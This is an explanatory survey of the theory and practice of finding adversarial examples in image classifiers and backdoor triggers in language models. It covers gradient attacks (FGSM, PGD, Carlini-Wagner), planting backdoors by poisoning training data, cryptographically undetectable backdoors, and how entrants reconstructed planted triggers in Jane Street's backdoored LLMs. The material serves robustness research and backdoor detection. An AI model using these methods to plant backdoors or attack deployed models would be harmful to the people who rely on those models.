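# How hard it is to find adversarial examples and backdoor triggers in neural networks

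## What is being searched for, and what makes a search hard

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. Even a well-trained network gives badly wrong outputs on some inputs, and research has concentrated on two kinds of these inputs. Adversarial examples are ordinary inputs, such as a photograph of a dog, that someone has altered very slightly so that the network gets them wrong. They exist even for networks that nobody has tampered with. Backdoor triggers are patterns, such as a coloured patch in the corner of an image or an odd phrase in a prompt, that set off a behaviour somebody planted in the network.

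Attackers search for adversarial examples to use them, and developers search for them to measure how fragile a network is. An attacker who plants a backdoor already has the trigger, so the people who search for it are those who downloaded or bought the model and want to know whether it is safe to run. The usual definition of an adversarial example goes back to a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the first demonstrations of backdoors in deep networks to 2017.

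### The network as a function

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) writes the output of a network as f(x, θ), where x is the input, a list of numbers, and θ (theta) is the list of parameters that training adjusts. For an image classifier, the output is a score for each possible label, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. After training, θ is fixed and only x varies, so most searches in this field are over x. One can also search for a small change to θ that would make the network fail, but that is a different sort of problem.

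The loss is a number that measures how far the network's output is from a chosen answer. Its gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change, and each slope gives the direction and rate at which the loss would move after a small nudge to that number. Training uses the gradient with respect to θ to adjust θ and lower the loss on known examples. An attacker holds θ fixed and uses the gradient with respect to x to find how to nudge every pixel at once to make the network more wrong.

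A norm measures the size of a change. The L∞ norm, which matters most here, is the largest change to any single number. An L∞ limit of 8 allows every value in an image to change by up to 8.

A language model takes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Unlike a pixel's brightness, a token can't be changed slightly.

### Two kinds of target

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition of an adversarial example. For an image x that the network classifies correctly, an adversarial example is x + δ, where the change δ has norm at most ε and the network gives x + δ a different label. The attacker may accept any wrong label or aim for a particular one.

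The perturbation limit ε rules out trivial solutions, such as replacing the dog with a cat. For small colour images, researchers usually set ε to 8/255, which is 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel brightness. *SORA* (2026) uses 8/255 for most datasets but 3/255 for greyscale images of tissue, because a larger change might alter the correct label as well as the network's answer. The attack success rate is the share of test images for which an attack finds a δ within the limit.

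Guo and colleagues define a backdoored classifier by two conditions. On clean inputs, it must be about as accurate as an untampered network. When the trigger appears, it must, with high probability, assign the attacker's chosen label to inputs from all the other classes. Attackers usually create a backdoor by adding examples that contain the trigger to the training data. For language models, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea as a conditional policy, in which the model's responses follow a target distribution if the trigger T occurs in the prompt and a baseline distribution otherwise. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a learned instruction to do something malicious when a certain phrase appears.

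The adversarial question is whether some small change alters the output for one given input, while the trigger question is whether a single pattern works on nearly all inputs. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that requiring the pattern to work across inputs makes the trigger question formally harder in the worst case. This requirement also matters in practice. The blogger zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, describes finding strings that reliably set off a backdoor when sent alone but worked less well in front of a question such as "What is the capital of France?" The fix was to search again using many questions at once.

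A pattern can work on every input without being a backdoor trigger. Universal adversarial perturbations, for example, fool an untampered network on most images. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from text. Adding the word "magnificent" to a film review makes a sentiment classifier lean towards "positive", though nobody planted that response. Whether a pattern is a trigger depends partly on its history, which the pattern alone doesn't reveal, so anyone who finds a string that works on every input still has to show that somebody planted it.

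A backdoor usually has working triggers besides the one that was planted. These alternatives help with trigger reconstruction, the attempt to recover a working pattern from a suspect model, because finding any one of them can expose the tampering. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted a five-token trigger in a small model of 270 million parameters and then tried fragments of it. Single tokens from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Results for larger models varied considerably, with no clear pattern by size.

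### Four meanings of "hard to find"

"Hard to find" can mean that few solutions exist. If a share p of all candidates works, random guessing takes about 1/p tries on average, and for a well-made backdoor p is tiny. But rare solutions can still be easy to find. A four-digit padlock has one working combination in 10,000, and a patient person can try them all in an afternoon. A search can also cover a space that contains no solutions. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which compares several ways of reconstructing triggers, had to leave one of them, PICCOLO, out of the tests on the trigger "mb" because "mb" was not in the list of tokens that PICCOLO tries.

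A search can also be hard because it takes a lot of computation. Doldo and colleagues note that the customary advice for testing a network is to run at least 1,000 gradient steps on each image. They add that doing this for the whole test set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, takes as many passes through the network as 100 rounds of training on ImageNet. The running time of BAIT, a published scanner for backdoored language models, grows with the number of tokens in the vocabulary. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT, it failed to finish within 24 hours on the smallest family of models they tested.

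The number of queries can limit a search separately from computing power. Someone who can reach a model only through a paid or rate-limited service may have ample computing power but be unable to ask enough questions. Conversely, the answers may contain enough information to identify the trigger while nobody knows a fast way to extract it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes these limits. Under one assumption, a reasonable number of examples, each labelled as trigger or not, is enough in principle to reconstruct the backdoor. The paper needs a second assumption to conclude that a computer could do so in reasonable time.

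In the strongest sense, a search is hard if no efficient algorithm exists for it, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Such hardness can be worst-case or cryptographic, and proofs of either kind rest on an assumption. A proof of worst-case hardness shows that no efficient algorithm solves every instance, though the instances people meet in practice may still be easy. A proof of cryptographic hardness shows that no efficient algorithm solves instances drawn at random from a particular construction. Wurm, who proves a worst-case result about triggers, points out that neither kind of hardness implies the other.

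*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a clear example of cryptographic hardness. Whoever trains the network plants a secret vector in it. Adding this vector to any input changes the input a lot but the output very little. (This is the reverse of the usual adversarial example, where a small change to the input has a large effect on the output.) Trying every candidate would eventually reveal the vector. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm that lacks the vector can find pairs of quite different inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close, even given all the network's parameters.

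### What the searcher has to work with

Even with the same network and the same list of candidates, a search can be much harder for one person than for another, depending on their access to the network. The broadest division is between white-box access, where the searcher has the parameters and can compute gradients, and black-box access, where the searcher sees only outputs. Some kinds of access fall in between, such as a service that also returns activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network.

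The difficulty of a search also depends on whether the searcher knows what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues, in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, assume that the bad behaviour is known and search only for the conditions that trigger it. This makes the search much easier, because the searcher can use the known target output to define a loss to minimise. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume no knowledge of either the trigger or the behaviour, which is closer to the situation of someone who has just downloaded a model.

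Clean data helps with checking that a candidate trigger works across inputs and isn't just a word like "magnificent". Li and colleagues use 50 clean examples per class. They object to methods that need a clean reference model, because anyone who has a clean model for the job could simply use it. The objection is fair when the reference model does the same job as the suspect model. It is weaker when the suspect is a modified version of a public model, because the original may lack what the modification was meant to add and still be very useful for comparison.

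In a public puzzle in early 2026, the trading firm Jane Street invited people to find backdoors it had planted in three language models of 671 billion parameters each and a much smaller warm-up model. Entrants could download all the parameters, query the large models and read their activations, and the unmodified originals were public. They were not told what the hidden behaviours were. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by an entrant called tushard, relays a later update from the organisers that about 15 people had found the warm-up backdoor and three had found the full trigger and behaviour of one large model. No one had fully identified the other two.

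On the warm-up model, zxsimon first amplified the differences from the original until the model began spelling out the digits of the golden ratio. With that output as the target, a gradient-guided search over tokens quickly found working triggers of two to eight tokens, most of them containing some form of "pi". The planted trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but general mentions of the number also triggered the behaviour. The same approach went wrong on the large models. For one of them, zxsimon guessed that the hidden behaviour was repeating "ODE" endlessly and found a string that produced it, but the organisers' trigger was a starting board for Conway's Game of Life, a grid puzzle in which cells live or die by fixed rules.

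*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs 1* describes how an entrant found the Game of Life trigger. Roughly a month of prompting and reading activations had not revealed it. On the last day, the entrant subtracted the original model's parameters from the suspect model's and looked at which tokens the difference favoured. Several contained the letter O and a full stop, which stand for live and dead cells. This comparison gave the entrant a clue to the trigger without changing the set of possible prompts.

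### Counting the candidates

It is natural to expect the bigger search to be the harder one, and a little arithmetic shows how badly that fails. Take an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour pictures 32 pixels wide and 32 high. With three colour values per pixel it has 3,072 numbers. Under the usual limit each may move by up to 8 steps either way or stay where it is, which gives 17 settings per number and

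17^3,072 ≈ 10^3,780

variants of the one picture. (The true figure is a little lower for pictures with very dark or very bright areas, where values run out of room.)

Now take a trigger of five tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, which is an ordinary size for a current language model. The count is

128,000^5 ≈ 3.4 × 10^25.

Trying every possible trigger at a million trials a second would take about 3.4 × 10^19 seconds, or roughly a trillion years. Even that rate is generous, since each trial means running the model at least once. Brute force is out of the question for both searches, but the image search has about 10^3,754 times as many possibilities, so on size alone it should be far harder than the trigger search.

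In practice, the image search is usually the easy one. Doldo and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained ImageNet classifier with a perturbation limit of 4/255, half the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and changed its answer in a median of three gradient steps. Even a full run of about a thousand steps is quick. In the benchmark of Cinà and colleagues, the basic gradient attack took under five minutes on CIFAR-10 networks with images in batches of 128, so at most a couple of seconds per image.

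The search for a trigger can fail. The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues gets the model to leak fragments of its training data and looks for the trigger among those, rather than trying all 10^25 candidates. It missed the backdoor in 5 of 41 models with the five-token trigger. Shorter triggers are not reliably easier to find. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) reports on two methods for reconstructing triggers. The weaker one recovered a one-token trigger every time and a three-token trigger in between a quarter and two thirds of runs, depending on the model and the data, but it recovered a two-token trigger in 0 of 20 runs on each of four models. The other method recovered the same two-token trigger in 14 to 19 of 20 runs on those models.

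Image and trigger searches are not entirely comparable. An image search has to fool the network on only one picture and can follow a gradient, while a trigger has to work on nearly every prompt and is made of discrete tokens. But difficulty also varies among image searches, where these differences don't apply. Doldo and colleagues found that on networks trained to resist adversarial examples, the attack takes thousands of steps on some images and never succeeds within the limit on others. The images have as many pixels as before and the attacker can still use gradients, so something other than the size of the search space must make these searches harder.

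## Why more input dimensions make adversarial examples easier to find

A larger image gives an attacker more candidates to search, but the nearest adversarial example is usually closer, at least relative to the size of the image. This is true even for an untrained classifier.

### A random linear classifier

Suppose the input x is a list of d numbers and the classifier has one weight for each, drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is positive and "no" if it is negative.

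The length of a list of numbers, written ‖x‖, is the square root of the sum of their squares. This is the L2 norm, and most of the theory below uses it in place of L∞. With random weights w, the score is typically about as large as ‖x‖ and equally likely to be positive or negative. The shortest way to change its sign is to move x along the direction of w. A move of length t changes the score by t‖w‖, so the answer flips at a distance of |score|/‖w‖. Since w has d entries of typical size 1, ‖w‖ is about √d, and so

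distance to the nearest sign change ≈ ‖x‖ / √d.

For a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel greyscale images, that is about 3.6% of the input's length. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 numbers, it is 0.26%.

The distance to an adversarial example shrinks as the number of input dimensions grows because many tiny changes add up. If every input number moves slightly in the direction set by the sign of its weight, all the changes push the score the same way, whereas random changes mostly cancel. With 150,528 input numbers, the coordinated change moves the score about 310 times as far as a typical random change of the same size.

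*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) also starts from a single neuron with d inputs. Before training, engineers normally set the weights to a size of about 1/√d, so that the neuron's output stays about the same size however many inputs it has. If an attacker can change each pixel by ε, each change shifts the output by about ε/√d, and the d shifts can add up to about ε√d. An earlier argument by Goodfellow and colleagues left out the shrinking weights and predicted growth in proportion to d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the √d growth for a wide class of deep networks at the start of training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that changes small relative to the input also flip the output of convolutional networks,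 which apply the same filter across an image, when their weights are random. Earlier proofs covered fully connected networks, and some also showed that gradient steps find the change.

These networks are untrained, but several results from 2018 seemed to show that no classifier, even a trained one, can keep its boundary away from the data.

### Concentration of measure

If we scale every pixel value to lie between 0 and 1, an image with d values is a point in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. For d = 150,528, opposite corners of the cube are √d ≈ 388 apart.

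The plane on which the average pixel value is one half cuts this cube in half. For a random point in the cube, the sum of the pixels has a standard deviation of √(d/12). The point's distance from the plane is the sum's deviation from its mean divided by √d, so it has a standard deviation of √(1/12), or about 0.29, whatever d is. All but about 1 in 2,000 points therefore lie within a distance of 1 of the plane, even though opposite corners of the cube are 388 apart.

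Concentration of measure is the more general fact that, in high dimensions, if a set fills at least half the cube, then nearly every point in the cube is within a modest distance ε of that set, whatever its shape.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, apply this to classifiers. Pick a class, say "dog", whose region (all the points that the classifier labels "dog") fills less than half the cube. Everything outside the region then fills more than half. Enlarge that outside set by ε, and the only points left over are those labelled "dog" that are more than ε from any other label. These are the safe points, and they have a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). Real dog images needn't be spread evenly, so let U be the highest density that they reach anywhere, where a perfectly even spread has density 1. The chance that a random dog image is safe is at most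 U times the volume of the safe points. This gives the bound:

P(misclassified, or has an adversarial example within ε) ≥ 1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

(The published theorem has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, point out that this is a typo and that the proof gives π.)

With an even spread and ε = 1, the right-hand side is 99.3%. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, but a change of norm 1 can be spread more thinly when there are more of them. Over 3,072 numbers, it averages between 4 and 5 steps per number on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, compared with less than one step over 150,528.

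The result covers every classifier, including a perfect one, but it has three premises. The images must follow a probability density over the cube, that density must have an upper limit U that does not grow too fast with d, and the region the classifier assigns to the class must fill less than half the cube. At most one class can fail the last premise. The bound would not apply to a classifier that could answer "don't know" over most of the cube, though an attacker could then push images into that region.

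The choice of norm also matters. The same formula holds for L∞, but with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, the right-hand side is about −4 even for a uniform distribution, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues can prove a stronger guarantee when a class fills only a tiny share of the cube, roughly ε or less. They also give examples of sets that nearly reach the L∞ bound, so a better proof would not improve it much.

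### From rare errors to nearby errors

This line of argument started with a toy problem in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018). Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained networks to tell apart points on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones, but a gradient search restricted to the inner sphere found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the search eventually stopped finding errors.

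Gilmer and colleagues prove that if a model misclassifies a given share of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error can't exceed a limit that shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. For 500 dimensions, their approximate formula gives a limit of 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and 0.23 at an error rate of 1 in 10 million. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000 slightly more than doubles the limit, so even very accurate networks can have errors close to almost every input.

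*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends this argument from spheres to any space with concentration of measure. The paper defines an adversarial example as a nearby point where the classifier's answer differs from that point's own correct label. The attacker therefore tries to reach the error region, the set of all points the classifier gets wrong.

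Suppose the classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, and that enlarging any region that fills at least half the space by a distance b leaves out less than 1% of the space. Then enlarging the error region by b must make it fill more than half the space. If it didn't, the remainder would fill at least half, and enlarging the remainder by b would leave out less than 1%. The error region fills 1%, so some error would lie within b of the remainder. This is a contradiction, because every point in the remainder is further than b from every error. Enlarging the error region by b a second time therefore covers more than 99% of the space.

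For inputs made of n independent bits, a lemma that Mahloujifar and colleagues use shows that changing about 2.3√n bits is enough to raise the error from 1% to 50%. For 10,000 bits, that is about 230 changes. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) cites earlier work that found the same increase for uniformly random bit strings, also with about √n changed bits. The number of changed bits grows with n, but their share of the input shrinks as 1/√n. These results prove that adversarial examples exist, not that they can be found efficiently, though *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that concentration can also yield polynomial-time attacks.

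Unlike the bound of Shafahi and colleagues, this argument does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and such classifiers are possible for the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, whose only operation on its hidden values is to square them, and with enough data it separated the spheres perfectly. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that needs only a modest amount of data to produce a classifier that is near-perfect even under attack. The geometry therefore places even rare errors close to correctly classified points, but it does not make errors unavoidable.

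### Real images are not spread out

Small changes to a photograph seldom fool human vision, which is also a classifier. If the bounds hold for every classifier, at least one of their premises must fail for photographs. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) identifies the premise about density as the weak one.

Pal and colleagues call a class concentrated if nearly all its images fit into a part of the space whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call this property localisation, which avoids confusion with concentration of measure. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised. Their proof reverses the earlier argument. The safe points of a class are those left after removing an outer layer of thickness ε from its region, and in high dimensions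 that layer holds almost all the volume. If most images of the class are safe, they must fit into the tiny part that remains.

Localisation alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could be packed into the same small part of the space. Pal and colleagues therefore add the condition that images of one class rarely fall within 2ε of the part that holds another. A robust classifier then exists, and it can be built by assigning each class its own small part plus a margin of ε around it. They also construct an example on the sphere in which one class is packed so densely around a single point that U is infinite. The bound of Shafahi and colleagues then guarantees nothing, and a flat cut through the sphere is a robust classifier. These results don't show that training would find a robust classifier.

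Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localisation in three collections of images: vegetable seeds, food, and pictures made by ten AI image generators. For each class, they computed the volume of the smallest box that contains all its images and is aligned with the directions in which those images vary most. They report the volume as a rate λ, where the volume equals exp(−λd).

λ rose with resolution, whereas it would have fallen if larger images were more evenly spread. For the seeds, the class average went from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, where a typical class fits into a box with a volume of about 10^−34,900. The food and generated images showed the same pattern. Some of the rise could be an artefact of having too few images, because at the largest size a class had little more than 30,000 images in 27,648 dimensions, and all of them were altered copies of far fewer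 originals. But λ was already large at the smallest size, where this problem is mild.

Images confined to such a small box must have a density of at least exp(λd) somewhere, and substituting this value for U makes the bound too weak to be useful. Even with λ = 0.80, the bound guarantees nothing unless the typical change per pixel is at least about half the full brightness range, which is enough to turn any picture flat grey. The successful attacks by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used changes tens to hundreds of times smaller.

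### The same pictures at four resolutions

Because the theory is uninformative, the effect of input size is better tested by attacking networks at different resolutions. Comparing MNIST with ImageNet would mix up the effect of size with the effect of subject, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues took large pictures from three collections and shrank the same pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on each side. For each collection and resolution, they trained four architectures in four ways: normally, on adversarial examples (adversarial training), on JPEG-compressed images, and on images cleaned by a denoising program. This produced 192 networks.

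They then looked for the smallest change that would fool each network on each image, and recorded its mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per value. The table gives, in millionths, the MSE that was enough to fool the most robust network at each resolution on 90% of images. The figures for targeted attacks, which aim for a particular label, are averages over the possible targets. The last two columns give the L2 norm of the whole change, calculated by multiplying the MSE by the number of values in the image and taking the square root.

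| Images | Attack | MSE at 64 | MSE at 128 | MSE at 256 | MSE at 400 | Norm at 64 | Norm at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Untargeted | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Seeds | Targeted | 2,550 | 332 | 160 | 97.1 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Food | Untargeted | 315 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.6 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Food | Targeted | 1,120 | 472 | 253 | 149 | 3.7 | 8.5 |
| AI-generated | Untargeted | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.48 | 3.28 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
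| AI-generated | Targeted | 246 | 85.1 | 16.3 | 12.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

When images grew from 64 to 400 pixels on a side, the MSE for untargeted attacks fell by a factor of between 6 and 22, so by this measure adversarial examples became much easier to find. But the number of values in an image grew by a factor of 39, more than the MSE fell, so the total norm of the change to the image increased in every row. Someone who measured attacks only by total norm would conclude from the same experiments that larger images are harder to attack.

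Per-pixel error is the better measure of whether a person would notice the change. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also hold the change per pixel fixed when they compare image sizes, because this keeps the ratio of picture to noise constant. Under the random linear classifier, the total norm should stay the same as images grow, so the typical change per pixel should fall by a factor of √39, or about 6. For the untargeted attacks in the table, it fell by a factor of between 2.4 and 4.7, so the trend is in the predicted direction but weaker, at least for the most robust networks. For an undefended ResNet-50 on the AI-generated pictures, the MSE fell 132-fold, and even the total norm roughly halved.

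A large image can have an adversarial example very close by and still take more queries to attack than a smaller one. *GreedyPixel* (2025) describes a black-box attack that works through an image pixel by pixel. With unlimited queries, its success rate approaches 100% at higher resolutions, but it needs more computation. With a fixed number of queries, it succeeds less often on larger images.

### The price of choosing the label

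Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that, under premises like those of Shafahi and colleagues, a targeted attack is only slightly harder than an untargeted one, even when the target class fills a small share of the cube. If that share is V, an extra distance of about √(ln(1/V)/π) is enough to reach the target class from half the cube, and the earlier argument applies from there. With 1,000 classes, the target may fill only a thousandth of the cube, which makes the extra distance about 1.5. For a share of one in a million, it is about 2.1. The extra distance does not grow with d as long as V stays fixed, so the extra change per pixel shrinks towards zero as images get larger.

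The measurements agree only in part. In the table, a targeted attack needs 2.2 to 3.9 times the MSE of an untargeted one, which is 1.5 to 2 times the norm. The ratio of the MSEs fell from 3.8 to 2.3 for the seeds and from 3.6 to 2.6 for the food. For the AI-generated pictures it fell at first but ended at 3.9, above where it started. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute this to the tiny changes involved, which make the ratio sensitive to small numerical errors. For the hardest target label, the ratio ranged from 3.0 to 6.5. The theorem can't explain these figures, because it too requires a bounded density, and real images don't have one.

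### Geometry, data or architecture

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not settle whether larger images are more vulnerable because of high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real images, or network design. The evidence is stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

Geometry alone is the weakest explanation. Its theorems are correct, but their premises fail for real images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so geometry does not prevent a network with a slightly higher error rate from being about five times as robust. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, also concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical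 adversarial examples by itself.

The distribution of the data seems to matter when the number of dimensions is fixed. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits to 56 by 56 by copying pixels, so that each image had 3,136 numbers, close to the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were still far easier to fool than those trained on the enlarged digits, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which makes them less tightly packed.

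The results on the same enlarged digits are evidence that higher dimension does not itself cause vulnerability. Shafahi and colleagues prove that enlarging images by copying pixels does not change the best achievable robustness, as long as the perturbation limit is scaled to match. Normally trained networks still became more vulnerable as the digits grew, so the added vulnerability came from the training.

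Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran a similar test on CIFAR-10, enlarging the images to as much as 256 by 256 by copying pixels. This added no information, and the networks' accuracy did not change with image size. Yet the gradients grew in line with √d, as the theory predicted for untrained networks, and vulnerability grew with them. Strong adversarial training weakened and eventually removed the effect, though accuracy had begun to fall by then. This is the best evidence that the effect comes from the networks rather than the data, since the data were held constant and a change in training made the effect disappear.

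Two further explanations involve both the data and the network. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that real data lie on a low-dimensional surface in the space of possible inputs. A network can classify points on the surface correctly and still misclassify points just off it, and the more dimensions the space has, the more directions lead off the surface. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates that the natural images people recognise as a given class vary in only about 20 dimensions, while the images a network confidently assigns to that class vary in about 135,000 of the 150,528 input dimensions. On this account, training determines the network's answers on the surface but leaves them largely unconstrained elsewhere.

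None of this fully explains the results for the photographs in the table. Adversarial training did not remove the trend there, perhaps because it was too weak or because a sharper photograph contains real new detail, which copied pixels do not. The size of the network's input layer can't be the whole explanation either. One of the four architectures resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it, so its network has the same number of inputs at every resolution. Without any defence, the MSE needed to fool it still fell by a factor of 6.5 to 26 as the original pictures grew.

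## Searching with gradients when inputs are continuous

An adversarial example can be close to the original input and still be hard to find. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) points out that concentration of measure explains why adversarial examples are common but not why simple methods find them easily. Daniely's proof for random convolutional networks doesn't explain this either, because it gives no algorithm for finding the adversarial change.

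Gradient search works because a network usually behaves much like the linear classifier of the previous section when the input changes only slightly. The gradient at the starting point therefore stays roughly accurate over the distance the attacker needs to move.

### Three gradient attacks

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input x, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every input number by the full perturbation limit ε:

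x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where y is the correct label. Under an L∞ limit each number can move by ε whatever the others do, so if the loss were exactly linear, no other permitted change would raise it more.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any number that has gone past the limit back to it. By default, *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for testing robustness, uses 100 steps of size 2/255 and a limit of 8/255.

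A network with two inputs is enough to show the difference. Let u₁ and u₂ be the changes to the inputs, in brightness steps, with a limit of 8. Suppose that the score of the correct label exceeds the score of the best wrong label by a margin of

s = 5 − u₁ + 2|u₂ − 3|.

The network is right as long as s is positive. At the start s is 11, and increasing either input lowers it. FGSM therefore moves straight to (8, 8), where s = 5 − 8 + 10 = 7, and the attack fails. The second input has gone well past 3, the point where its slope reverses. PGD with a step size of 2 notices the reversal:

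| Step | u₁ | u₂ | Margin s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | −1 |

After four steps the network is wrong. A fifth step would take u₁ to 10, and the projection would return it to 8.

FGSM and PGD look for an adversarial example within a fixed limit. The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017 looks for the nearest one instead. In its L2 form, it minimises

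‖δ‖² + c · max(s(x + δ), 0),

where δ is the change to the input. The first term keeps the change short, and the second penalises it for as long as the network still gives the right answer. If the constant c is too small, the search settles for a change that doesn't fool the network, and if c is too large, it finds a change that is longer than necessary. The attack therefore repeats the minimisation with different values of c and keeps the shortest change that works. In the example, the nearest adversarial examples lie just past (5, 3), at an L2 distance of 5.8, whereas PGD stopped at a distance of 8.9.

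### Why one step is enough in a random network

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) gave the first proof that a gradient method finds these L2 perturbations in a large class of networks. The proof covers networks with random weights and ReLU activations, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, and it requires each layer to be much narrower than the one before. It follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and shows that the output changes sign after a path of length roughly ‖x‖/√d, the distance given in the previous section. Few of the clearly active neurons switch off over so short a path, so the gradient can't shrink to near zero before the sign changes.

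Unlike the concentration theorems, this result doesn't assume anything about how the inputs are distributed. It therefore applies even to tasks where some other classifier would be robust, as human vision seems to be.

Later papers relaxed the condition on width and replaced the continuous path with a single step. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, give a particularly clear account of why one step is enough. Scale the input so that its length is √d. In a wide random network with a smooth activation function, the following then hold with high probability, up to constants and logarithms:

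- the output has a size of about 1;
- the gradient has a length of about 1;
- moving a distance R changes the gradient by at most about R/√d.

Changing the output's sign means moving it by about 1, which takes a step of length about 1 because the slope is about 1. For a photograph with 150,528 numbers, a step of that length changes the gradient by roughly 0.26%. The network is therefore nearly linear over the distance the attacker needs to move, although it may be very complicated across the whole input space.

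*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to deeper networks, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another. Montanari and Wu removed this condition by proving a weaker form of near-linearity. Earlier papers had shown that the network is nearly linear in every direction around x, but Montanari and Wu needed this only along the gradient, because the attack moves only along that line.

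All of these networks are fully connected. In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a single gradient step also works in random convolutional networks. Write f(x) for the output, whose sign is the network's answer. The proof rests on three lemmas, each of which holds with high probability for constants a and C that depend on the architecture:

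1. The output is small: |f(x)| ≤ a.
2. The gradient is large: ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ C.
3. The gradient is nearly constant nearby: ‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ C/3 for every x′ within a distance of 2a/C from x.

Suppose that f(x) is positive. The gradient starts with a length of at least C and changes by at most C/3, so its length is at least 2C/3 everywhere in the ball of radius 2a/C around x. Following it downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers the output by at least

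(2a/C) · (2C/3) = 4a/3.

The output started at a or less, so it ends at −a/3 or less and the answer has flipped.

This argument is for gradient flow, which adjusts its direction as it goes. A single step keeps its original direction, so the proof must also show that the output keeps falling along that direction. A gradient that has changed by at most a third of its original length still has a component of at least two thirds of that length along its original direction. A step of length 2a/‖∇f(x)‖ therefore also lowers the output by at least 4a/3.

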